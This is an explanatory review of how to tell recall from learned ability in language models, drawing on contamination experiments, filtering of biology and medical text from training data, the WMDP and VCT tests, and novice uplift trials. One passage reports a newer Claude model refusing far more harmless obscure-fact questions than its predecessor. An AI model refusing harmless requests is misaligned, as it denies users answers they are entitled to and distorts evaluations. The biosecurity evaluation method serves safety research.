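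In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used both altered questions and a deliberate leak. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Scores rose with both model size and the number of copies, and jumped at about 100 copies. Those 100 or so copies made up a fifth of the smallest model's training text but 2% of the largest's, so the larger models did better with a much smaller share of leaked text.

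When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to 0.04% or less at every size, so the copies had not taught the models to solve such problems reliably. A smaller benefit is still possible, because models trained without the test also scored about zero, and partial progress would not have shown up in accuracy.

The loss was more sensitive. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the models' loss on problems with changed numbers in 14 of 17 conditions, but raised their loss on the original test if they had seen many copies of it. Apparently the models were learning something general while forgetting the stored solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the original test.

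The experiment also suggests a way to test for leaks without altering the questions, which is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0 (no randomness) to 1 cut scores by a factor of about 2 in models trained on at most 10 copies of the benchmark, and by a factor of up to 40 in models trained on many more. A model that depends on a memorized solution may be unable to recover from one wrong token. But none of these models could solve the problems without a leak, so the experiment can't show how the score would change for a model that could.

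Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that one copy of the test can lower loss more than unlimited computing power spent on clean text seems too strong. They fitted a loss curve to models trained without the test and found that adding a single copy to the training data took almost every model below the curve's floor. But that floor, 3.59, is equivalent to choosing among 36 equally likely tokens, which is implausibly high for worked mathematics. It probably reflects the difficulty of extrapolating from five small models trained on general web text.

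### A clean copy of each model

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, started with two sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and two of Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion), all of which could already do some mathematics. They trained two copies of each model on a further 25 billion tokens, with the GSM8K test set repeated five times near the beginning of one copy's training text and left out of the other's. They then tested both copies on GSM8K and on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions.

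If C is the accuracy of the contaminated copy and U that of the clean one, the effect specific to the leaked questions is

$$d=(C_{\text{original}}-U_{\text{original}})-(C_{\text{altered}}-U_{\text{altered}}).$$

Suppose the contaminated copy scores 64% on the original questions and 51% on the altered ones, while the clean copy scores 60% and 50%. The clean copy's 10-point drop shows that the altered questions are harder even without a leak, so the contaminated copy's 13-point drop would overstate the effect of the leak. Subtracting the two drops gives a d of only 3 points. Difficulty can't explain those 3 points as long as the alterations make the questions about equally harder for both copies.

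By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the leak made little measurable difference to GSM8K scores. Its effect reappeared after fine-tuning on GSM8K's separate training questions, usually as an advantage of 2 to 4 points. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, d was greater in the larger model of each family. After reinforcement learning, d was smaller in the larger model, because the larger contaminated models also improved on the altered questions. The same leak could therefore make d grow or shrink with model size, depending on later training.

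These results are tentative because each family had only two sizes and the error bars don't include variation between training runs. GSM8K also has only 1,319 test questions, so at 50% accuracy the 95% margin on a difference between two models is nearly 4 percentage points, as large as the biggest effects.

Fine-tuning can also cause memorization that a test score does not reveal, even when no test question has leaked. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters after 3 and 10 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same, 75.6% and 76.4%, but perplexity on the reference solutions was about 4.5 times as high after 10 passes, a pattern they call over-memorization.

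The model with more training was also slightly less robust. When Ruan and colleagues added a neutral opening sentence to the answer prompt, it averaged 72.4%, while the other model averaged 74.1%. On six less familiar mathematics tests, it averaged 58.1% and the other model averaged 60.2%, though a single test accounted for about half of that difference.

Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, larger ones had higher test accuracy, but their perplexity also rose faster with overtraining. Accuracy and over-memorization can therefore both increase with model size. However, the comparison did not measure robustness, and high perplexity on one reference solution may only mean that a model strongly prefers another valid solution.

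### Values known to be memorized, and values never seen

Outside researchers can't add benchmark questions to a commercial model's training data or obtain a version trained without them, so Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) used controls in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*. They asked nine models, one from each of three size classes in the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, to estimate molecular properties from written structures without any examples. The three main datasets all date from before 2018, so the models could have trained on them.

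The negative control was a set of antiviral potencies from 2025, after the models' training data ended, so it shows what scores look like without recall. The positive control was a set of atomic weights and Wikipedia boiling points, which the models had almost certainly memorized. It shows whether the method can detect recall at all. Without it, a failure to find memorized values could just mean the method was too weak.

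The method compares the digits of each answer with those of the true value. A good estimate may get the first digit right, but the next should then match only about one time in ten, whereas a recalled value should continue to match. The table gives pooled results, with the median correlation between predicted and true values in the last column.

| Data | First three digits right | Second digit right when the first is | Correlation |
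|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 0.33% | 10.8% | 0.78 |
| Lipophilicity (preference for fat over water) | 0.33% | 11.6% | 0.39 |
| Atomization energy | 0.16% | 17.8% | 0.01 |
| Antiviral potency, unseen | 0.13% | 9.3% | 0.37 |
| Boiling points, memorized | 42.2% | 81.7% | 0.88 |
| Atomic weights, memorized | 95.9% | 99.9% | 1.00 |

Results on the three older datasets look like those on the unseen one. The 17.8% for atomization energy is above chance because the second digits in that dataset are unevenly distributed. The third digits matched no more often than chance.

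Size trends alone would not have separated the two groups, because performance can improve with size even without exact recall. Across the three Gemini models, exact recall of boiling points rose with size from 37% to 60% to 75%. Across the three GPT-4.1 models, the correlation for solubility rose from 0.41 to 0.78 to 0.86, but no model got even 1% of the solubility values right to three digits. The curve for atomic weights was nearly flat, because even the smallest models recalled almost all of them.

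The digit test rules out exact recall of a large share of the solubility values but, as Busch and colleagues acknowledge, not approximate recall or associations with parts of a molecule. The unseen antiviral data are better evidence of learned structure. GPT-4.1's predictions correlated at 0.69 with potencies it could not have recalled, compared with 0.03 for the smallest model in its family.

### When an alteration misleads

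Busch and colleagues also disguised the questions by hiding the property's name, reversing and rescaling the values, and replacing the characters in each written structure with others. Each prompt in this experiment included 1,000 worked examples, so a model could still look for a pattern. Under the full disguise, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation fell from about 0.72 to 0.35 for lipophilicity, but only from 0.96 to 0.92 for solubility.

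The digit test found no exact recall in either dataset, so the larger drop may not be a sign of leaked answers. The disguise also prevented the model from using its knowledge of chemistry, which is a legitimate way to answer. Busch and colleagues recommend treating a collapse like this as a sign of "contamination or shallow heuristics", a stronger conclusion than their digit test supports.

An alteration can also make a task easier. For atomization energy, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation rose from about 0.06 to 0.44 under the full disguise. The original values are large negative numbers that several models handled badly, and training may also have biased the model's predictions for this property. If some answers to such a test had leaked, the altered version could hide the leak's effect on scores because it is easier.

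Altering a question does not always prevent recall. When the researchers hid the property's name in questions about memorized boiling points, the share of answers that also had the second digit right fell only from 87% to 83%. Stronger models could undo the rescaling if they knew the property's name. If larger models are better at recognizing the original question after it has been altered, recall can raise both curves together, which would look like evidence of learned structure.

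It therefore helps to check whether altering the questions changed their difficulty. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) rewrote MMLU questions as a subject, the attribute in question and any necessary context, then gave both versions to two strong commercial models. Of the questions that a model got right in at least one version, it got about 90% right in both, so the rewriting seems to have changed the difficulty little. But only about a third of the questions passed the quality checks, and the commercial models may have memorized MMLU.

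In the same paper, familiarity with a question did not mean a higher score. Three models with 7 billion parameters could recite the answer options for 6.5% to 7% of MMLU questions, but their accuracy on those questions was 47% lower than on the rest. Reciting the four options doesn't require knowing which one is right, so a leaked question without its answer may add little to a score.

### New facts, asked about directly and indirectly

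Allen-Zhu and Li showed with invented biographies that rewording a factual question does not rule out recall. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested reworded questions with real facts and much larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 126 facts about events, such as elections and sports results, that happened after the models' training data ended. In the direct test, they asked for each fact in new words.

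| Parameters | Direct questions right, trained on questions and answers | Direct questions right, trained on translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 38% | 13% |
| 3 billion | 45% | 14% |
| 32 billion | 63% | 26% |
| 72 billion | 72% | 34% |

With question-and-answer training, accuracy rose nearly log-linearly with model size, by about 20 points for each tenfold increase, on questions that the models had never seen in that wording. Earlier knowledge explains little of the rise, because before fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model answered 8% correctly and the two largest 15%. The trend comes mostly from recall. The kind of exercise also mattered, as the smallest model trained on questions did better than the largest trained to translate the same facts from French.

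In an indirect test, the models had to use the facts in a broader context. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 21% of these questions correctly, compared with 45% of the direct ones. Jan and colleagues report that scores on both kinds of question rose with model size, but that the largest model still did much worse on the indirect ones. They take the gap as a sign that the models had not fully integrated the new knowledge.

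Some of the indirect questions also require other facts. For example, one fact was that India beat South Africa by 7 runs in the final of the 2024 T20 cricket World Cup. The matching indirect question asked which teams had lost recent finals by the smallest margins, so a model that knew the 2024 result could still fail if it didn't know the earlier ones. Asking the indirect questions again with the relevant fact in the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from this extra difficulty.

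## Models trained with hazardous text removed

Kocyigit and Yildirim compared copies of a model trained with and without a leaked test. Developers can make the same comparison for a whole subject through data filtering, which means removing text on that subject before training. If the model trained without the text lacks an ability that the other model has, the ability depended on that text. If both models have the ability, the filtered model either inferred it from the remaining data or learned it from text the filter missed.

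Filtering the training data is a more direct test than tracking how accuracy rises with parameter count, because it removes one possible source of the answers without changing the model's size.

An ability that disappears when text is removed did not necessarily depend on memorization, because a model also needs data to learn structure. Suppose a developer removes every page that contains the sum 417 + 285. A model that only memorizes sums can no longer answer it, but a model that learned to add from other sums still can. If the developer removes all arithmetic, neither model can answer it.

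| Text removed | Model that memorizes answers | Model that learns a structure |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test cases | Fails | Still answers |
| The whole subject | Fails | Fails, unless other text teaches the same structure |

Huang and colleagues removed a narrow set of examples when they held out half the pairs in their planted tasks. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about a hazardous subject has to remove a much wider range of text. If the model then lacks an ability, that shows only that the ability needed text on that subject.

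A capability that survives filtering is also ambiguous evidence, because a model can learn from small traces of a subject left in the data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, which picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

### Hazardous biology at one model size

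O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show how the effect of filtering changes with size. O'Brien and colleagues leave that to future work.

Their filter had up to two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had classed as relevant to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178.
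2. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms.
3. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase.
4. The weak filter did the same in the main phase. In the final 50 billion tokens, it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which let about half of them back in.

In a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share is probably higher in ordinary web text, where relevant documents are rarer. The strong filter therefore removed much general biology, including text from which a model might have learned principles as well as facts.

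The filter also missed some relevant text. If 1% (an invented figure) of the 410 million documents in the main phase were relevant, a filter that caught 98% of them would still miss about 82,000.

Average accuracy on four general tests was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one, so a general loss of ability can't explain the filtered models' lower scores on hazardous biology.

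### Questions that a model can guess

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 four-option questions. It covers knowledge that is related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three larger models given the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. A filtered model could therefore score fairly well without any of the knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

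To reduce this problem, O'Brien and colleagues made two other versions of the test. One drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options. After adjusting for length, it counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

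| Questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

When O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, the strongly filtered model did no better than random guessing. On the full test, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing, and that result alone could suggest that it had inferred much of the missing biology from other text.

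The 868-question version falls in between, perhaps because it still contains cues. It keeps any question that at least one of the three models guessed wrong, and those models' overall scores imply that they would still average about 30% on the 868 questions without reading them. The models trained on filtered text scored only 4 or 5 points higher, so much of their apparent remaining knowledge may be guesswork.

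Dropping the guessable questions also discards some evidence of what a model has learned. Filtering the training data lowered scores on these questions by 17 to 24 points, so the unfiltered model was not relying on superficial cues alone. A model that has learned the subject can sometimes pick out the one true statement among four without the question. On the version that scores answers separately, even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so a little knowledge surviving in a filtered model would be hard to detect.

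A model's test score can rise without the model learning the facts being tested. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false versions of the removed papers, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further, but scores often rose. The researchers suspect that training on text that resembled biology papers made the models better at exploiting cues in the test.

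Two further results suggest that the filtered models lacked stored facts rather than the ability to use them. The models did well on a separate set of questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise their WMDP-Bio scores, which would be surprising if the knowledge were present but hidden. However, the questions with passages were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the passage, so a model could answer them without having learned any principles of biology.

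O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of documents. They expect it to work less well against tendencies that don't depend on precise facts, such as producing toxic text. This fits the explanation that their results reflect recall, but a specialized rule that appears in only a few documents would be just as easy to filter out.

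### Medical text at six model sizes

Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered and filtered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using more training text for the larger ones. Models this small can't do much with hazardous subjects, so Rathi and Radford removed medical text instead and tried to preserve related knowledge such as general biology.

One study compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Only about 23% of the documents in its training data contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the documents classed as medical were not medical. Filtering whole documents therefore either leaves many medical passages in or removes a lot of other text.

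For the token filter, Rathi and Radford used a small classifier to label each token in context, then tried two ways of handling the medical tokens. Loss masking kept these tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. Removal also masked the loss, and it replaced each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

To express the effect as a loss of computing power, they compared each filtered model with the unfiltered series.

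1. Plot the unfiltered models' loss on medical text against the computing power used to train them, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and join the points.
2. Take a filtered model trained with computing power C and measure its loss on the same text.
3. Find the computing power C′ at which the unfiltered curve reaches that loss.
4. Divide C by C′ to get the slowdown.

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-removal model with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power.

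These ratios can be converted to model sizes because computing power grows roughly with the square of the parameter count when training text grows in proportion to parameters. By this conversion, the largest model trained with document filtering performed about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, and the largest model trained with token removal performed about as well as one with about 22 million. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million parameters, well above 22 million, so the estimate of 7,000 for token removal seems to require either an even smaller model or extending the curve.

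A large slowdown can also correspond to a moderate difference in loss. If each tenfold increase in computing power cut the unfiltered loss by 10% (an invented rate), a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 17% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 50% higher.

### Why the effect grows with size

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models' loss on medical text still fell with size, but more slowly than the unfiltered models' loss. If the two losses follow the power laws

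$$L_{\text{unfiltered}}=k_1C^{-\alpha},\qquad L_{\text{filtered}}=k_2C^{-\beta},$$

then the slowdown is

$$\frac{C}{C'}=\left(\frac{k_2}{k_1}\right)^{1/\alpha}C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

It increases with C whenever β is smaller than α.

Larger models predicted medical text better than smaller ones even when a filter had removed most of it from their training data. Some of this improvement probably came from general skill with language, and some from medical tokens that the filter missed. Better performance on a subject at larger model sizes is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned much from text about that subject, whether facts or rules.

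The widening gap is the part of the trend that depended on medical text. Recall would explain it, because a larger unfiltered model can store more medical facts, while a filtered model has few to store. But learned rules could also explain it, because Huang and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer rules, and filtering out a whole subject removes the examples of its rules too. A better test would remove particular medical facts at every model size and keep the text from which a model could infer them.

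The size trend also rests on loss alone, which is a slightly unfair measure here because loss masking directly stops a model from being trained to predict the tokens it is later tested on. A high loss could therefore partly reflect a lower tendency to produce medical words. For this reason, Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models medical exams and open questions. They found that smaller models, even when trained without a filter, did too poorly on the exams for the results to be informative.

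The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores outside biology and medicine did not drop noticeably. On open questions, the models trained with token filtering gave far fewer correct answers, and their answers were less coherent and relevant. One model explained that bullying, peer pressure and social media can lead to botulism, without treating botulism as a form of food poisoning. When filtering removes basic concepts like this as well as facts, we can't tell much from a filtered model's failure about whether the unfiltered model would have recalled the answer or worked it out.

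When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to an accurate set of labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. Xu and colleagues' results make this plausible, because their larger models needed fewer exposures to memorize an excerpt. The filter may also miss useful text because Rathi and Radford's classifier identifies tokens about medicine, and some text that improves a model's medical ability may not look medical.

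### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot provides a less controlled case with a far larger model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

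Only the first two figures are relevant to the removal. Removing the hazardous text doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. That calculation is valid only if nothing else differed between the two versions.

Much else differed between K3 and K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists several changes in training:

- Moonshot used substantially more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success.
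- It ran this training jointly across hundreds of kinds of task.
- It reworked its training system so that extra computing power would bring steady gains.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Maier concludes that the new model uses the same base. The hacking score rose by 57 points in the version without the cuts and by 48 in the released version, apparently without any increase in size.

If K3.1 Pro shares a base model with K3 and Moonshot cut the material only from the later training, K3.1 Pro would still contain whatever K3 had learned about cyberattacks from its original data. The surviving ability could come from that data, from relevant material that Moonshot missed, or from general programming skill, since exploiting a software flaw depends partly on understanding the code. To separate these explanations, Moonshot would have to retrain the base model without the material.

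## What a trend across model sizes tells an evaluator of dangerous knowledge

Few evaluators can retrain a model without its hazardous text, so most have to rely on the scores of existing models. When larger models answer more questions about dangerous subjects, it matters whether the extra answers come from memorization or learned structure. Recall is limited to what somebody has published, but a model that has learned how a biological or chemical system behaves might also help with a problem that no publication covers. Removing a few documents from its training data would probably not remove that ability.

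Recall can still be useful to a malicious user. The relevant facts may be scattered across hundreds of papers in several specialities, and someone without training may not know what to search for. A model that supplies them on request does much of the searching for the user, even if it infers nothing new. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how much a model can recall and whether it can infer new facts, but most tests combine the two in one score.

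### Two tests of hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that O'Brien and colleagues later used in their filtering experiments. It asks four-option questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that leads to, is close to or is part of what an attacker would need, and removed any they considered sensitive. An early version had 4,157 questions. The version now in use has 3,668, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on getting models to withhold selected knowledge.

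According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into a working sequence of steps.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a 2025 benchmark from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as explaining why an experiment gave an unexpected result. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no others. With six statements there are 63 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds less than 2% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP. Human experts score 22%, according to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

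### Scores by model size

The Llama 3 family provides the closest thing to a clean series of model sizes. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on WMDP's biology questions (WMDP-Bio) rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. That is 11 to 12 points for each tenfold increase in size.

Size is a much poorer guide when the models come from different developers. Meta compared its coding model, CWM, with larger open models, including these two.

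| Model | Total parameters | WMDP-Bio | VCT, text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 32 billion | 78.1% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 86.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 83.2% | 25.7% |

On VCT, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b beat Qwen3-Coder, a model four times its size, by 15 points. Qwen3-Coder is a programming model, so its training may have given less weight to biology. Meta also ran gpt-oss-120b at a high reasoning setting, an option Qwen3-Coder doesn't have.

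Even models of similar size can differ by nearly 20 points on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model with 6.9 billion parameters, which scored 53%. They measured 67% for OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters and 72% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They say one reason for their model's lower score is that it trained on far less text.

Among recent large models, size seems to have little effect on scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models on a revised VCT with 107 text questions. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 50.5%, the same as Kimi K2.6 with about 1 trillion. Reflection AI's Beam, with 501 billion, scored 52%. The best score was 56.4%, and human experts scored 21.1%. With so few questions, the standard error on each score is nearly 5 points, so these results can't rank the leading models.

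### Rising scores as a sign of understanding

Recall could produce the Llama series' rise on WMDP-Bio, even though the rise looks like growing expertise. On the obscure-facts benchmark in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, where models have little but memory to rely on, accuracy rises by about 16 points per tenfold increase in size. This rate isn't directly comparable to the one on WMDP-Bio, because each depends on how hard the questions are, but it does show that accuracy can rise that steeply without understanding.

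Part of the rise may come from larger models being better at comparing the answer options, rather than from knowing more biology. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 72% on all of WMDP-Bio but only 46% on the subset for which O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options.

*LABEL* (2026) gives a harmless example of a rise that seems to follow how much text is available. It reports how well Qwen2.5 models identify the conditions a drug treats (indications), those it treats outside its official approval (off-label uses) and those that make it unsafe to take (contraindications). Guessing would score 20%. The second column gives the share of the tested facts that Wikipedia mentions.

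| Kind of fact | In Wikipedia | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indications | 16.8% | 31.5% | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| Off-label uses | 10.5% | 28.5% | 35.0% | 35.8% |
| Contraindications | 6.7% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 27.2% |

Accuracy rose most for the kind of fact Wikipedia covers best, and hardly at all for the kind it covers worst. A model that had learned how drugs act on the body should have been able to work out some contraindications, but even the largest model did little better than guessing on them. With only three kinds of fact, the match with Wikipedia could be a coincidence, and contraindications may be harder for other reasons. Even so, someone who saw only the first row might have taken the rising accuracy for growing medical understanding.

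A score can also rise because larger models refuse less. While developing Beam, Reflection AI trained safety-tuned versions with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, using the same data and recipe. The larger version's refusal rate on harmless requests was 49% lower. If a small model refuses some questions on a biology test, a larger one could score higher by refusing fewer of them, even if it has no more knowledge of biology.

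### Flat scores as a sign of safety

A flat curve may only mean that scores are already too close to the test's maximum to rise much further. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), every model beat the human expert score of 60.5% on WMDP-Bio, and the top three scored between 86% and 88%.

A harder test can separate models that score the same on a saturated one. In Meta's comparison, the open models gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick both scored 86% on WMDP-Bio. On VCT they scored 40.7% and 27.3%, a gap slightly larger than the combined margin of error.

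Refusals can hide knowledge too, and may even make a newer model look less knowledgeable. On the obscure-facts benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, and on tier five of seven they rose from 15% to 85%. Taken at face value, the drop in score would correspond to a model more than 20 times smaller. If Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as its predecessor, refusals explain most of the gap. Bojie Li, who built the benchmark, considers this explanation plausible but unproven.

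Those questions were harmless. The distortion can be larger on hazardous questions, which developers deliberately train models to refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a biology test on which released models scored about 0% because they always refused. An evaluator can't infer from such a score what the models know.

Counting refusals separately shows how much they affect accuracy. On a set of advanced biology questions, Reflection AI found that Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and that excluding refusals raised its accuracy only from 37.9% to 39.8%. For VCT, the report counts refusals as errors and doesn't list them separately. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided the problem on WMDP by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the four options, which works even when the model would have refused to answer.

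### From a small model's failure to a larger one's

VCT's scoring makes it hard to extrapolate from the poor results of small models. Suppose that every question has six statements and that a model's errors on them are independent. A model that judges 70% of statements correctly scores only 12%, because it must get all six right to earn credit for a question. At 80% it scores 26%, and at 90% it scores 53%. A developer whose small model scored 12% might expect little from a larger one, even though a modest improvement on each statement would take it past the human experts.

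In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) counted how many statements had to be added to or removed from people's answers to biology questions to make them correct. Using the same count on models of different sizes would give partial credit, which could show progress well before exact scores improve.

Some jumps, like the one Gu and colleagues found with invented biographies, would remain under any scoring rule. Small models also missed the rare rules Huang and colleagues planted. Hazardous facts and hazardous skills are both likely to be rare in ordinary text, so a small model could miss either and a larger model could learn it.

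A small model's failure is more informative when we know its cause. Karmim and colleagues' models failed some two-step questions at every size, apparently because the training data lacked the right examples, so more parameters alone would probably not have helped. But an evaluator can reach that conclusion only by examining the training data, which few developers publish.

### Whether recalled knowledge is harmless

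A model that only repeats published text may still help people more than a search engine does. Zhang and colleagues tested a related question by giving novices eight sets of biology tasks, letting some use AI models while others had only the internet. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%.

Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. The VCT result also comes from only ten people, each of whom worked on some questions with AI and on others without it.

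One exception suggests that supplying published knowledge was an important part of how the models helped. In a long virology exercise, both groups received the main paper they needed, and the AI group did no better (53% against 58%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper meant participants needed to read rather than search for information. The evidence is weak, because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a section and the models refused some requests, but it fits the idea that models help most when people would otherwise struggle to find the right information.

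The study found that novices with ample time and a search engine often failed to find what a model could tell them, though it can't show whether the models recalled their answers or worked them out. The fact that information is public is therefore a poor reason to consider a model's recall of it harmless.

### Why leading models rarely form a size series

Most leading commercial developers don't publish parameter counts, and estimates based on how well models recall obscure facts are too rough to replace them. For Claude Opus without extended reasoning, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates about 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Bojie Li attributes the decline after 4.6 to more frequent refusals and doesn't think the models shrank.

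Successive versions may also come from separate training runs. Two models with the same base often make the same mistake about an obscure fact. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 56% of the time. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the figure was below 10%. Bojie Li takes this as a sign of retraining, though the comparison covers at most a few dozen shared errors. If the training data changed between versions, a difference in their scores can't be attributed to size.

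Test-time computation also complicates the comparison. On the obscure-facts benchmark, letting a model reason before it answers helps most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with the most obscure. The amount of reasoning can therefore change the shape of a recall curve as well as its height. Reflection AI ran every model at its highest available reasoning effort, which is a sensible way to find out what each can do, but it means that the amount of computation varied between models.

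### Trials, laboratory results and thresholds

A trial with people measures whether a model would help someone do harm more directly than a trend across model sizes does. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They worked in a laboratory for eight weeks without technical instruction. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

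The trial had so few successes that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On partial progress, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Zhang and colleagues' participants used models of the same generation and gained much more, probably because they worked on a screen, while Hong and colleagues' participants worked at a laboratory bench. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. An evaluator would not have predicted such a small benefit in the laboratory from a rising VCT curve. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their result as a worst case, and the models in their trial are now more than a year old.

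Laboratory results can also show that a model has gone beyond recall. In "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. A model can't have memorized test results for proteins that didn't exist before, so this kind of success in a single model is evidence of learned structure, even without a trend across model sizes. Specialized biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result isn't due to GPT-6.2 alone.

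Developers combine such evidence with test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Meta rated CWM "moderate" and Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited", in both cases largely because the model added little to what other open models could already do. Reflection AI also ran a planning exercise with 20 novices, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The group using Kimi, the larger model, had the higher average, but one person earned about 85% of that group's points, so the difference is not evidence that model size had an effect.

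A standard that compares each model with its rivals also shifts as the rivals improve. The best VCT score in Meta's comparison was 40.7%, and the best in Reflection AI's was 56.4%, on a slightly different version of the test. Each new model could add little to what existing models can already do, while models as a whole became more capable.

Anthropic instead has separate thresholds for help with non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons. "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the non-novel threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

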